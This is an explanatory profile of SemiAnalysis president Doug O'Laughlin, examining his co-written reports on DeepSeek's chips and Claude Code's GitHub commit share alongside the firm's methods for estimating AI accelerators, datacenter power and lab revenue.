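# Doug O'Laughlin at SemiAnalysis, and the firm's estimates of AI chips, datacenters and lab compute

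## How Doug O'Laughlin came to SemiAnalysis, and the post of president

Doug O'Laughlin is a semiconductor analyst and the president of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers computer chips, datacenters and artificial intelligence. Dylan Patel started the firm alone in 2020 and remains its chief executive. O'Laughlin joined some years later, having already written a paid newsletter, Fabricated Knowledge, which explains the chip industry mainly to investors. He has continued it since joining.

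SemiAnalysis also began as a newsletter. In *Bridging the Gap Between Business and the World's Most Important Industry*, the firm describes its subject as the whole supply chain, from the equipment and materials for making chips to the AI models that run on them. A June 2025 ChinaFile profile of O'Laughlin names investors, technology companies and policymakers as the firm's audience.

An AI accelerator is a chip for training and running AI models, such as an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) or Google's TPU. Compute is the processing capacity that a lab owns or rents, which analysts measure in chips, operations or electrical power. Hyperscalers are companies that run very large cloud datacenters, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their capital expenditure, or capex, is the money they spend on servers, buildings and other long-lived assets. The technology podcast Latent Space puts it at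 about $180 billion for Google and $200 billion for Amazon. Export controls are US rules that restrict which chips and chipmaking tools companies may sell to China and some other countries. They also bind foreign firms. Patel told Latent Space that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, would have to obey them under any Taiwanese government, because Taiwan relies on American banks and equipment.

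### From value investing to a chip newsletter

O'Laughlin came to chips from finance. He worked at the investment firm Bowie Capital earlier in his career, according to the August 2025 programme notes of TBPN, a daily technology talk show. Latent Space's February 2026 interview with him, *Claude Code for Finance + The Global Memory Shortage*, has a chapter titled "From Value Mule to Semis". Value investors buy shares that look cheap relative to the worth of the business, and O'Laughlin used the name "mule" on Twitter. The host of *#4 Doug O'Laughlin (@FoolAllTheTime)*, an undated podcast episode, expected many listeners to know him from an anonymous account there.

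Summify's *Claude Code for Finance + The Global Memory Shortage* (2026), an automated digest of the Latent Space interview, traces his change of field to 2018 and to ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest patterns on chips. The digest misspells Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code as "Cloud Code" throughout, so the date may also be wrong.

O'Laughlin taught himself about semiconductors through their history. In ChinaTalk's *Semis 101 with Asianometry and Fabricated Knowledge*, an interview from before he joined SemiAnalysis, he said that the earliest chips had few enough transistors for a person to follow, and that later ones were the same thing at a vastly smaller scale. Chip testing made sense to him only after he read a history of Teradyne, which makes test equipment. He couldn't follow a textbook on metrology, the measurement of features on a chip, until an engineer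 talked him through it.

He did not think he needed that depth for ordinary issues of the newsletter. He told ChinaTalk that he wrote almost everything from a financial perspective, and that a "medium-level understanding" was enough to work out what a technology meant for a company's economics. When an important supplier published only in Japanese, he could translate its accounts and question its competitors, who often told him a good deal. Every chip company's suppliers, customers and rivals know part of its business, so an outsider who talks to enough of them can piece together what the company does not publish.

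By 2022 the newsletter had readers inside the industry. McLellan (2022), in *Who to Read on Semiconductors*, recommended it on the blog of Cadence, a company that sells chip-design software. He described its writer as having a background in finance and analysing quarterly results for a financial audience, but also digging into the technology. The newsletter cost $25 a month. He next recommended SemiAnalysis, which he listed as a separate publication by Dylan Patel.

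### Moore's law and the idea the two men shared

Moore's law goes back to a 1965 prediction by Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel. In its usual form, it is the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip (the tiny switches that do its work) doubles every two years. That is growth of about 41 percent a year, or 32 times as many transistors after a decade.

Investors care more about the law's economic side. According to Semi Doped (2026), a podcast on the chip industry, Moore's law is fundamentally a claim that the cost of each transistor has to fall. Rock's law, another rule of thumb, works against this, because it says the cost of a chip factory, or fab, doubles every four years. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a new fab that makes as many chips as one from four years earlier costs twice as much but puts four times as many transistors on each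 chip, so the factory cost per transistor halves. If the transistor count takes four years to double, the factory cost per transistor doesn't fall.

Costs have kept rising. Semi Doped puts the price of ASML's current extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine at about $250 million and its successor at about $400 million. A fab needs around fifteen of the current machines. If it needed as many of the new ones, the total would rise from about $3.75 billion to about $6 billion.

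Meanwhile the doublings have slowed. Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2024 that memory chips kept pace with Moore's law until 2012 and have made only incremental gains since. He thought logic chips, which do the calculating, were still improving by somewhat more than 10 to 15 percent a year in density and cost. At 10 to 15 percent, a doubling takes between five and seven years. "The end of Moore's law" is therefore a fair description of memory but an exaggeration for logic, where progress has slowed a great deal but continues.

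O'Laughlin built an investment case on this change, which the Latent Space interview covers in a chapter titled "Moore's Law Ends Thesis". His reasoning is roughly that as long as every generation of chips delivered more computing for less money, software companies could take cheap hardware for granted. Once those automatic savings ran out, anyone who wanted much more computing had to buy more chips or pay for better-designed ones, which gave suppliers the power to raise prices. According to Summify's digest, O'Laughlin applies the argument above all to Nvidia, which controls several layers of the technology, and shares Patel's conviction about the future of memory and compute.

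Both men have looked for the next gains outside the transistor. O'Laughlin told ChinaTalk that the industry now cared about little except advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit. In *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, Patel said the largest improvements come from designing the AI model, the software and the chip together, so that several twofold gains multiply into a hundredfold one.

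The thesis also depends on demand. Expensive transistors help chip companies only if customers want far more computing anyway, as they did because of AI. If demand had been flat, the same slowdown would have given people less reason to replace their hardware, and chip companies would have suffered.

### Patel, O'Laughlin and the decision to charge

On a Latent Space cooking programme, Patel largely confirmed a rumour that O'Laughlin had talked him into starting a newsletter on Substack, a platform where writers sell subscriptions. By his account, Patel had written about hardware for years, on internet forums and an anonymous blog, when he came across O'Laughlin's posts. He found them interesting and thought he could do it "a lot better". O'Laughlin asked why he was still posting on WordPress, and told him to write under his own name, move to Substack and charge. Patel at first refused to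 charge. He said he gave in because O'Laughlin had told him too many times, and that without that push SemiAnalysis might still be a niche anonymous blog with some consulting on the side.

In other interviews he has told parts of this differently. He told Sequoia Capital that he worked as a quantitative analyst at a small risk firm and started SemiAnalysis in 2020, with two posts on the same day. By then he was writing under his own name, because someone he had argued with online had revealed who he was. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he put up his first paid post in late 2021 because someone had failed to pay him for a report. The post was about photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers spread on silicon wafers, and he had 40 paying subscribers when he woke the next morning.

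The two accounts of why Patel began charging are compatible, since repeated urging and an unpaid bill could both have led to the decision. The accounts of his anonymity are harder to reconcile. If SemiAnalysis carried Patel's name from 2020, then either O'Laughlin advised him to stop hiding it before that, or Patel has misremembered the order of events. The move to Substack also took longer than the anecdote suggests, since McLellan found SemiAnalysis still in transition from its own website in August 2022. SemiAnalysis later left Substack, and Patel and Best (2025) marked its return that October in *Dylan Patel’s SemiAnalysis is back on Substack*. Patel is the only witness to the main point, that O'Laughlin pressed him to sell subscriptions, but he has no obvious reason to credit a colleague with his own firm's business model.

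### When O'Laughlin joined

It is unclear exactly when O'Laughlin joined. Patel told Latent Space only that "a few years" passed between when he began charging and when O'Laughlin joined, and O'Laughlin's profile on the firm's website doesn't include a date.

Other records suggest that O'Laughlin probably joined SemiAnalysis between May and November 2024 and was president by January 2025 at the latest. Smartkarma's *Douglas O'Laughlin* shows that he was posting research on the investment platform under the name Fabricated Knowledge on 2 May 2024. This is weak evidence that he had not yet joined, because he kept the newsletter after he did. The evidence that he had joined by November is firmer. Stratechery's *ASML*, an index of articles from the business newsletter Stratechery, dates a joint interview with Patel and O'Laughlin to 14 November 2024, and the description in Stratechery's *SemiAnalysis*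 mentions "big plans for SemiAnalysis". He was president by 22 January 2025, according to Metacast's *Doug O'Laughlin on the Semiconductor Industry Dynamics and Outlook* (2025), which also lists him as founder of Fabricated Knowledge.

O'Laughlin did not found or co-found SemiAnalysis, though some podcast summaries say he did, and Summify's wording is "founding or joining". *Dylan Patel*, SemiAnalysis' profile of its chief executive, describes a "solo venture" in 2020, and Patel's placeholder from before the first Substack issue welcomed readers to "SemiAnalysis by me, Dylan Patel". The mistake probably comes from introductions like the one on Metacast, which put "president" of SemiAnalysis next to "founder" of another publication.

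### What the president does

O'Laughlin joined a small company that then grew quickly. Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he began hiring in mid-2022 and had 14 people by October 2024. He told Latent Space that there were 60, and in 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that there were 90. He said many were engineers and many others came from hedge funds, and that they argued constantly over whether a technology or its cost mattered more.

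SemiAnalysis' profile *Doug O'Laughlin* says that, as president, he shapes the firm's strategic direction and builds up its core research. SemiAnalysis also sells a product called Core Research, separately from its newsletter and forecasting models, so the second task probably includes running a line of business as well as improving the analysis. The profile is promotional and doesn't say who reports to whom or who approves an estimate before the firm publishes it.

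Patel's titles are founder, chief executive and chief analyst, which suggests that he has the final say on both research and the company. The director of research leads the work on AI infrastructure and compute, and according to SemiAnalysis' *Dan Nishball* covers networking, AI systems and the economics of "neoclouds", the newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs. The TBPN notes describe O'Laughlin's analysis as centred on strategy, market intelligence and competition across the AI supply chain, which on paper is the part of the firm's work closest to his old trade.

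He also speaks for the firm in public, sometimes with Patel. Schneider (2025) billed the two together as SemiAnalysis for a February *ChinaTalk* conversation about hyperscalers' capital spending and the ranking of AI companies.

Fabricated Knowledge continued after O'Laughlin took the new job, and SemiAnalysis calls it its sister publication. An undated directory entry, Sidestack's *Fabricated Knowledge*, lists more than 58,000 free subscribers and more than 1,000 paying ones, at $50 a month or $400 a year. That monthly price is twice the one McLellan gave in 2022. Another undated directory entry, Reletter's *Fabricated Knowledge*, lists the publication as a weekly with 283 issues.

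His longer research now appears at SemiAnalysis. The firm's profile lists five reports under his name. The oldest is an attack on Intel's management and culture. The later ones cover the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, Nvidia's 2025 product plans, Huawei's competitor to Nvidia's largest systems, and the prospect of advertising in ChatGPT.

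## What the jointly written reports claimed, and how the claims fared

SemiAnalysis' longer reports usually have several authors. Two of those O'Laughlin co-wrote made claims specific enough for outsiders to test. One, from January 2025, estimated how many AI chips the Chinese company DeepSeek could use. The other, from February 2026, forecast how much public code Anthropic's Claude Code would be writing by the end of the year.

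### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek began inside High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI for trading. High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the US restricted their sale to China, and spun DeepSeek off in May 2023. In December 2024 DeepSeek released a language model called V3, and headlines soon put its training cost at about $6 million. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that works through a problem step by step before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at less than a tenth of the price. The release shook stock markets because it suggested that AI companies might need far fewer chips than they had planned to buy.

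Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, replied on 31 January that DeepSeek had much more hardware than the headlines implied. O'Laughlin was one of the four authors, along with Reyk Knuhtsen, and the byline calls him only "Doug". They estimated that DeepSeek had:

- access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s;
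- server capex of about $1.6 billion; and
- costs of $944 million for operating the chips.

The Hopper generation includes the H100 and two versions that Nvidia made for China under US export rules. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The H20 calculates much more slowly but has more memory, which helps when a company runs a finished model for users. Patel and colleagues corrected other people's claim that DeepSeek owned 50,000 H100s.

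Their own count of 50,000 chips leaves it unclear how many were already running in January 2025. The H800s and H100s add up to 20,000, so most of the other 30,000 would have to be H20s, but the authors also wrote that DeepSeek had orders for many more H20s. "Access" is also imprecise, because High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips, kept them in more than one place and used some of them for trading.

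Server capex of $1.6 billion works out at $32,000 a chip, including its share of the server. But the authors call themselves "confident" only of hardware spending well above $500 million, which is less than a third of that total. They don't say what period the $944 million operating cost covers. Over one year, it would come to about $2.15 per chip per hour. DeepSeek assumed that renting an H800 cost $2 an hour, and a rental price has to cover the chip as well as its operation. The $944 million therefore almost certainly covers several years.

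The free part of the report explains how DeepSeek could have obtained so many chips. High-Flyer started buying early, and US export controls lagged behind Nvidia's sales. It does not show how SemiAnalysis arrived at the figure of 50,000 chips. SemiAnalysis credits the charts to itself, in one case together with Lennart Heim, an AI compute researcher, and refers readers to its paid Accelerator Model for more detail. The discussion of export controls is also for subscribers. Other readers can check whether the numbers are consistent with each other but can't trace their sources.

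### What the $5.6 million covered

In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek (2024) counted 2.788 million GPU-hours of training (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Pre-training, in which the model learns from a large body of text, took 2.664 million. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training, which shapes how it responds, took 5,000. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost is $5.576 million.

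This figure is compatible with SemiAnalysis' estimate, because it covers only the final training run, while SemiAnalysis estimated the company's total stock of hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which would have taken about 57 days. If Patel and colleagues were right about the stock, the run used a fifth of the H800s and 4 percent of all the Hopper chips. A stock of 50,000 chips provides 438 million GPU-hours a year, of which V3 used 0.6 percent. The rest would have been available for experiments, other models, serving users and High-Flyer's trading.

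Patel and colleagues called the "$6M" headline wrong and compared it to presenting one item from a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. They added that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that Anthropic would not have raised billions if that were all it needed. They were right, but the mistake lay in how other people used the number. DeepSeek had stated in its report that the $5.576 million excluded earlier research and test runs.

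The correction went too far when Patel and colleagues listed the cost of owning the hardware among the things the figure left out. A rental price already includes a share of that cost for the hours of the run. The figure omits the share that covers the rest of the chips' lives.

Other critics suspected DeepSeek of understating the run itself. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found this implausible and showed why with a short calculation. As a rule, training takes about six operations for each parameter that a model uses and each token it reads. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and a token is a word or part of a word. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

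6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An H800 can perform at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that DeepSeek used. Over the reported pre-training hours, the chips could have performed about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and training used about 23 percent of that. Epoch AI considered this unimpressive and thought the real puzzle was why the run had cost so much. It explained that V3 sends each token to a few of 256 specialised parts, which sit on different chips, and that moving the data between them takes time. If DeepSeek had secretly used twice as many hours, its chips would have worked at less than 12 percent of their maximum.

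*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses more general formulas and reaches a similar result, about 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3. Epoch AI's calculation is weakest on the amount of training text, a figure it took from DeepSeek. The number of parameters is easier to confirm, because DeepSeek published the model.

Patel and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek's paper on R1 did not mention compute. They argued that DeepSeek left it out deliberately, because the amount would have revealed that it had more chips than people thought. Epoch AI estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost only about $1 million, and warned that this could be double the true cost because it had guessed one training setting. DeepSeek later put the cost at $294,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is 147,000 GPU-hours, or three days on the cluster that trained V3. The figure is DeepSeek's own, and the company may have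 spent much more on experiments. But if it is roughly right, disclosing R1's training compute would not have revealed extra chips, and Patel and colleagues were probably wrong about why the paper omitted it.

The count of 50,000 has been neither disproved nor firmly supported. *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025) returned to the company in July and did not revise the number in the free part of the report. After DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) and four colleagues observed in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* that the model just fits into the memory of a server with eight H20s. That is consistent with DeepSeek relying on H20s, but it doesn't help determine how many the company has.

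The firm changed its explanation of DeepSeek's low prices. In January, Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling its service at cost to gain market share. By July, DeepSeek's web traffic had fallen below its level at R1's release, while use of its models through other companies had grown nearly twentyfold. Zhou and colleagues argued that DeepSeek cared little about having users of its own. It made them wait many seconds for an answer so that each chip could serve more people at once, and kept as much compute as possible for research. The later explanation fits the evidence better, since a company trying to win customers would be unlikely to make them wait so long.

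The broader prediction from January held up well. Patel and colleagues rejected the idea that cheaper models would leave the world with too many chips, citing rising H100 rental prices. They also told readers not to be surprised if costs fell another fivefold by the end of the year. By July OpenAI had cut the price of its leading model by 80 percent, a fivefold fall, although its costs may not have fallen as much. In April 2026 Kan and colleagues were writing about a "Great GPU Shortage".

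### How compute became a revenue forecast

The second report, *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, moves from the chips a lab has to the money it can make with them. O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros, Nanos and two other authors published it on 5 February 2026. Substack's byline lists the last two only as "2 others", so it doesn't show whether Patel was one of them.

Claude Code is an AI agent that takes a goal from a user, reads the relevant files, makes a plan, writes the code and checks it, without waiting for instructions at each step. The authors expected it to help Anthropic grow much faster than OpenAI in 2026.

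They reached that forecast in two stages. SemiAnalysis' datacenter model tracks the buildings that Anthropic and OpenAI use and estimates when each will have power. The authors concluded from these estimates that Anthropic would add as much power as OpenAI over the next three years, while delays held OpenAI back. A second model converts capacity into annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions and contracts. They justified this step only with the clause "more compute means more revenue". They used this model to calculate that Anthropic was already adding more revenue each month than OpenAI, and that a lack of compute would limit its growth.

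The reasoning works if customers want more than a lab can supply, because the lab can then sell whatever capacity it adds. There was some evidence that Anthropic was in this position. Zhou and colleagues had found that Claude 4 Sonnet slowed by 40 percent after its release, which they attributed to Anthropic serving more users on each chip. But a lab also has to choose to sell its compute. By SemiAnalysis' own account, DeepSeek preferred to use most of its compute for research, so a revenue forecast based on its chips would have been far too high.

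The same weakness appeared in the firm's forecast for Microsoft. In the Claude Code report, O'Laughlin and colleagues admit that they had recently and "wrongly" predicted faster growth in Microsoft's revenue. They had relied mostly on the large number of GPUs it was renting out and its growing use of outside capacity. Microsoft then told investors that it had given many of its new GPUs to its own products and researchers, uses that brought in less revenue at the time. Had it put all the GPUs from the two latest quarters into Azure, its cloud business, Azure's growth figure would have been above 40. The admission is useful because firms that sell forecasts have good reason to emphasize their successes. The same report also claims credit for predicting that the cloud company CoreWeave would miss its capex guidance.

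The lead in products proved less secure than the February report suggested. Kan and colleagues wrote in April that nearly all of SemiAnalysis' engineers had used only Claude for coding until OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and that most now switched between the two companies' tools. They also joked that the firm was famous for "shilling Claude". Such enthusiasm is a reason to check the firm's forecasts against outside measurements, though it doesn't make them wrong.

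### The forecast for GitHub

Those measurements exist for the report's best-known claim. O'Laughlin and colleagues wrote that Claude Code was the author of 4 percent of public commits on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A commit is a saved change to a project. They also wrote that, on its current course, Claude Code would account for more than 20 percent of all daily commits by the end of 2026. After giving the 4 percent figure, they claimed that AI had "consumed all of software development", which that figure does not support.

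The 4 percent figure itself was sound. Claude Code normally adds a signature to its commits, so others can repeat the count. Conffab's *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) counted 180,000 signed commits in the week of 29 September 2025, or 0.7 percent of 27.7 million public commits. In the week of 16 March 2026, it counted 2.6 million out of 57.8 million, or 4.5 percent.

"Current course" could mean very different things. If Claude Code's share had kept rising by the same number of percentage points each week, it would have reached about 11 percent at the end of the year. If it had kept growing by the same proportion each week, it would have passed 20 percent by late July. The forecast therefore assumed that growth would slow, but not by much.

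The forecast will probably miss. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), which has data up to 1 December, counts 3.8 million Claude Code commits in the latest week. That would be only 6.6 percent of public commits even if their number had not grown since March. The true share is probably lower, because GitHub's monthly commits have risen sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*.

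Some of Claude Code's work carries no signature. In a sample of commits from 2023 to 2025, *The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) found that developers disclosed their use of Claude 80.5 percent of the time, against 9 percent for GitHub's Copilot. Adjusting Amplifying's count for Claude's rate raises Claude Code's share to about 8 percent. Some of Amplifying's other series also look broken. In one, the count for a Google agent falls from thousands of contributions a week to nine. But to reach 20 percent of even March's total, Claude Code would need 11.6 million commits a week, three times as many as Amplifying found.

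Claude Code's share of pull requests comes much closer to the forecast. A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to a project, and Amplifying found Claude Code's mark on 17.5 percent of the public pull requests that people and programs opened on 30 November. According to GitHub figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents from all companies drafted 17 percent of pull requests in March and more than 40 percent in September. O'Laughlin and colleagues were right that agents would soon do a large part of the work on GitHub, but their forecast was about commits, and for commits it looks too high by a factor of two or more.

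Individual projects on GitHub also differ widely from the average. Nesbitt (2026), in *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages*, examined 5,682 repositories (stores of project code) for the software that the most other projects depend on. According to a Russian summary of that work, Antipov (2026), *Доля коммитов с участием нейросетей на GitHub выросла в десять раз*, the share of commits that openly credited any AI tool rose from 0.48 percent in August 2025 to 5.32 percent in July 2026, and Claude Code received 57 percent of the credits over the year. Ten projects supplied about two fifths of the commits crediting AI, while four in five active repositories had none. The software that others rely on most had changed much less than the February report suggested.

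### The claimed return on an agent

O'Laughlin and colleagues also estimated that an American office worker costs an employer $350 to $500 a day, while an AI agent costs $6 to $7. They wrote that an agent that handles "even a fraction" of the work would return 10 to 30 times its cost.

The return depends on the size of that fraction. An agent that did the whole job would return 50 times its cost at $7 against $350, and 83 times at $6 against $500. A return of 10 to 30 times therefore implies that the agent does between a fifth and about a third of the job. The authors did not show that agents were doing that much. They cited a 2025 survey by the programming website Stack Overflow in which only 31 percent of programmers used coding agents, and programmers were the earliest users.

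The daily price may also be too low. It matches a $200 monthly subscription spread over 30 days, whereas the worker's cost looks like a cost per working day. Over 21 working days the subscription comes to about $9.50 a day, and the agent would have to do between a quarter and more than half of the job to reach the range of 10 to 30. Neither daily price includes the time people spend checking the agent's work. The agent could still be a bargain, since even 5 percent of a $350 day is worth $17.50, but the range of 10 to 30 is an illustration rather than a measured result.

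### Other reports, and what a byline shows

*DeepSeek Debates* carries both O'Laughlin's and Patel's names. O'Laughlin certainly wrote or co-wrote the four other reports on his SemiAnalysis profile, but the profile doesn't show whether Patel was a co-author. Patel signed the July 2025 follow-up on DeepSeek without O'Laughlin.

Readers can't tell from a shared byline who made an estimate, wrote the argument around it or approved the result. The order of the names is weak evidence, because SemiAnalysis doesn't explain how it is chosen. The credits in the Claude Code report are somewhat better evidence. The report credits the count of commits to the firm's Tokenomics Team and the power figures to its datacenter model. It credits Fabricated Knowledge with the idea that agents will become a new layer on top of existing software, and that older software will decline as broadcast television did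 after the internet arrived. O'Laughlin probably supplied much of the argument about which companies would gain and lose, which is close to what he wrote before he joined, while colleagues produced many of the numbers. *DeepSeek Debates* has no comparable credits, and his share of the 50,000-chip estimate is unknown.

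## How SemiAnalysis makes and sells its estimates

SemiAnalysis sells fourteen datasets that it calls industry models. Three of them produce most of its figures on AI compute. The accelerator model counts chips, the datacenter model tracks the buildings and electricity that the chips need, and the tokenomics model calculates what AI companies can earn from them. Each combines estimates of what already exists with forecasts for later years. Customers get an Excel workbook and an online dashboard.

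### Where the information comes from

SemiAnalysis' *Frequently asked questions* lists three sources of original research: analysts' contacts across the industry, more than 40 conferences a year, and a laboratory where the firm takes new hardware apart. O'Laughlin has said the number of conferences is about 100. The firm also uses public material, such as company filings and customs data for its model of chip factories.

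SemiAnalysis also compiles parts lists. One gives component prices and total power use for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized system. Another set covers more than 20 datacenter designs. The firm uses that set to estimate the cost per megawatt of over 75 types of equipment, then applies those costs to the sites in its datacenter model.

Anyone with enough time could collect the permits and filings again, but outsiders can't do the same with the information from contacts, because SemiAnalysis doesn't name them or publish how many of them support a given number. In its job advertisements, SemiAnalysis asks analysts to check important claims against independent evidence and to keep announced, contracted, installed and available GPU capacity apart. A cloud company may announce far more chips than it ever installs, so an analyst who counted announced chips as installed could overstate the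 company's compute several times over.

### Counting the chips

SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model* covers 22 vendors, more than 85 products and more than 60 buyers, quarter by quarter from 2021 to 2030. The firm counts each product twice, once from each end of the supply chain.

One count starts with chip companies' orders for silicon wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor. Multiplying the number of wafers by the number of chips that fit on each and the share that work gives the number of processors a company could have. Similar calculations for packaging and memory show how many of those processors it could finish. According to SemiAnalysis, HBM is the tightest limit for most accelerators.

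The other count is of actual shipments. SemiAnalysis says it tracks them independently of capacity, but explains much less about how. It follows the racks that manufacturers such as Quanta assemble for customers such as Meta and Microsoft, which is probably part of its method.

The firm then reconciles the two counts. If suppliers have capacity for a million chips and only 700,000 seem to have shipped, analysts can look for a shortage of some other part, a low yield or a buyer they have missed. SemiAnalysis doesn't explain which count it uses when they disagree. Agreement between the counts is weaker evidence if one contact has influenced both.

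The model estimates how many chips are shipped, their average price and how many each buyer holds. SemiAnalysis converts each buyer's holdings into compute by multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed and by the share of that speed that training normally achieves. That share was about 23 percent for DeepSeek's V3, so an error in it can matter as much as an error in the chip count.

In March 2024 the firm used this work to test a remark by Elon Musk, who had said that the AI compute coming online seemed to grow tenfold every six months. In *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) estimated that total AI compute was growing 50 to 60 percent a quarter, which compounds to about 2.3 to 2.6 times in six months. They argued that supplies of packaging and HBM were growing far too slowly for a tenfold rise.

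### Following a datacenter from land to electricity

SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* covers more than 6,000 sites and 200 companies from 2017 to 2032. Its main measure is critical IT power, the electricity available to computers and networking equipment. This excludes power used for cooling or lost in the building's electrical system.

The firm documents this method more fully than the one for chips. It follows each site through five stages:

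1. Property records and permits show who is assembling land and what they plan to build.
2. Satellite images show when builders clear the ground and put up steel. Software flags the changes.
3. The roof, backup generators and cooling equipment indicate how much computing the building can support.
4. Utility filings and freedom-of-information requests show when the site gets power.
5. Analysts compare the finished site with their estimates of chip shipments.

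SemiAnalysis sets its own date for each site and explains to customers when it disagrees with the operator. It then adds up the sites by company and region and compares the totals with the power each company's chips will need.

A datacenter's size is easier to establish than who uses it and for what. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes a public project that uses similar images and permits, warns that it may be unclear who owns a datacenter's chips and who uses them. SemiAnalysis sells figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's power in each building, split between training and running models for users. Satellite images can't show that split, so the firm must get it from contacts, contracts or assumptions. It doesn't say which in its public description.

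SemiAnalysis is more open about the gaps in its separate China model, which covers more than 1,000 buildings. It warns that the model probably misses many projects under 30 megawatts, as well as datacenters that governments and businesses build for themselves. It records announced projects with no visible construction but leaves them out of its charts.

### From megawatts to a number of chips

Patel and his co-authors published enough of their arithmetic to show how they convert power into a chip count. Nvidia's H100 uses up to 700 watts. Its share of the processors, memory and other parts in an eight-GPU server adds about 575 watts, for a total of 1,275. Storage, management servers and the network between servers raise the total to 1,389 watts per GPU.

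The building also uses power for cooling and loses some in its electrical equipment. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power entering the building divided by the power that reaches the IT equipment. At the PUE of 1.25 in the authors' example, each H100 needs 1,736 watts of the building's supply.

For a site with 100 megawatts, the count depends on what the analyst includes:

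| What the 100 megawatts must supply | Watts per chip | Chips |
|---|---:|---:|
| H100s alone | 700 | 143,000 |
| H100s and their servers | 1,275 | 78,400 |
| The above, with networking and storage | 1,389 | 72,000 |
| The above, with cooling and losses at a PUE of 1.25 | 1,736 | 57,600 |
| The same at a PUE of 1.5 | 2,084 | 48,000 |
| A 1,200-watt chip with the same supporting equipment, at a PUE of 1.25 | 2,361 | 42,400 |

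The first row is a mistake, because chips can't run without servers. The other rows give a range of about 42,000 to 78,000 chips. The best answer for H100s in this configuration is 72,000 if the 100 megawatts is critical IT power, and closer to 58,000 if it is the whole building's supply. Companies often announce a number of megawatts without saying which they mean.

The 1,200-watt row assumes that a more powerful chip needs no more supporting equipment than an H100, so the real number of chips could be lower. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to sell chips of 1,000 to 1,500 watts. An analyst who knows a site's power exactly but guesses the wrong chip generation can still miscount the chips by a quarter or more.

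Electricity use needs another adjustment. The authors assumed that equipment draws 80 percent of its maximum on average. With a PUE of 1.25, the two adjustments cancel out (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), so a cluster of 20,480 H100s that needs 28.4 megawatts of IT capacity also draws about that much from the grid on average. If the adjustments didn't cancel out, using average consumption in place of capacity would give a different GPU count.

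### From chips to revenue

SemiAnalysis' *Tokenomics Model* starts with the stock of chips that each lab and cloud company holds, then estimates how many tokens that stock can produce. The estimate depends on the hardware, the design of the AI model and the kind of work, since a long coding task makes different demands from a short chat.

Separately, the firm tracks how many tokens people use in applications such as ChatGPT, through direct connections to AI models, and in products such as the coding tool Cursor. It combines usage with prices and costs to forecast revenue, profit and the return on investment in chips. It then uses expected growth in revenue and usage to estimate demand for hardware, with separate figures for training and for serving users.

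Suppose a system produces 10,000 tokens a second and its owner sells them at $2 per million. It makes 36 million tokens an hour, which sell for $72. If it runs at half that speed, or customers want only half the tokens, the owner gets $36. Revenue is speed times price times use, so errors in the three multiply.

The speed is hardest to estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that matter most, because they don't disclose the size and design of their leading models and SemiAnalysis has to infer them. DeepSeek publishes its models, so others can run them and measure their output. SemiAnalysis also doesn't explain how it counts use inside applications whose owners keep the numbers private. Counting demand separately is still better than simply assuming, as the Claude Code report does, that more compute brings more revenue.

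### The forecast that changed in 11 days

SemiAnalysis puts estimates for past years and forecasts for future years in the same series. An estimate of 2025 shipments is wrong if analysts miscounted, but a forecast for 2029 can also be wrong because lenders, voters or customers changed their minds.

On 13 November 2026 the firm cut its accelerator forecasts, 11 days after the previous release, according to 456X Semi-AI (2026), in *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*. It left 2026 almost unchanged, at $392 billion. That figure was mostly an estimate by then, with seven weeks of the year left. The later years were forecasts, and they changed a great deal. The table combines numbers from 456X Semi-AI, a newsletter, with those in EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026):

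| Year | New spending forecast | Change from earlier forecast | Growth on previous year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2027 | $627 billion | −19% | 60% |
| 2028 | $758 billion | −28% | 21% |
| 2029 | $796 billion | −41% | 5% |
| 2030 | $923 billion | −40% | 16% |

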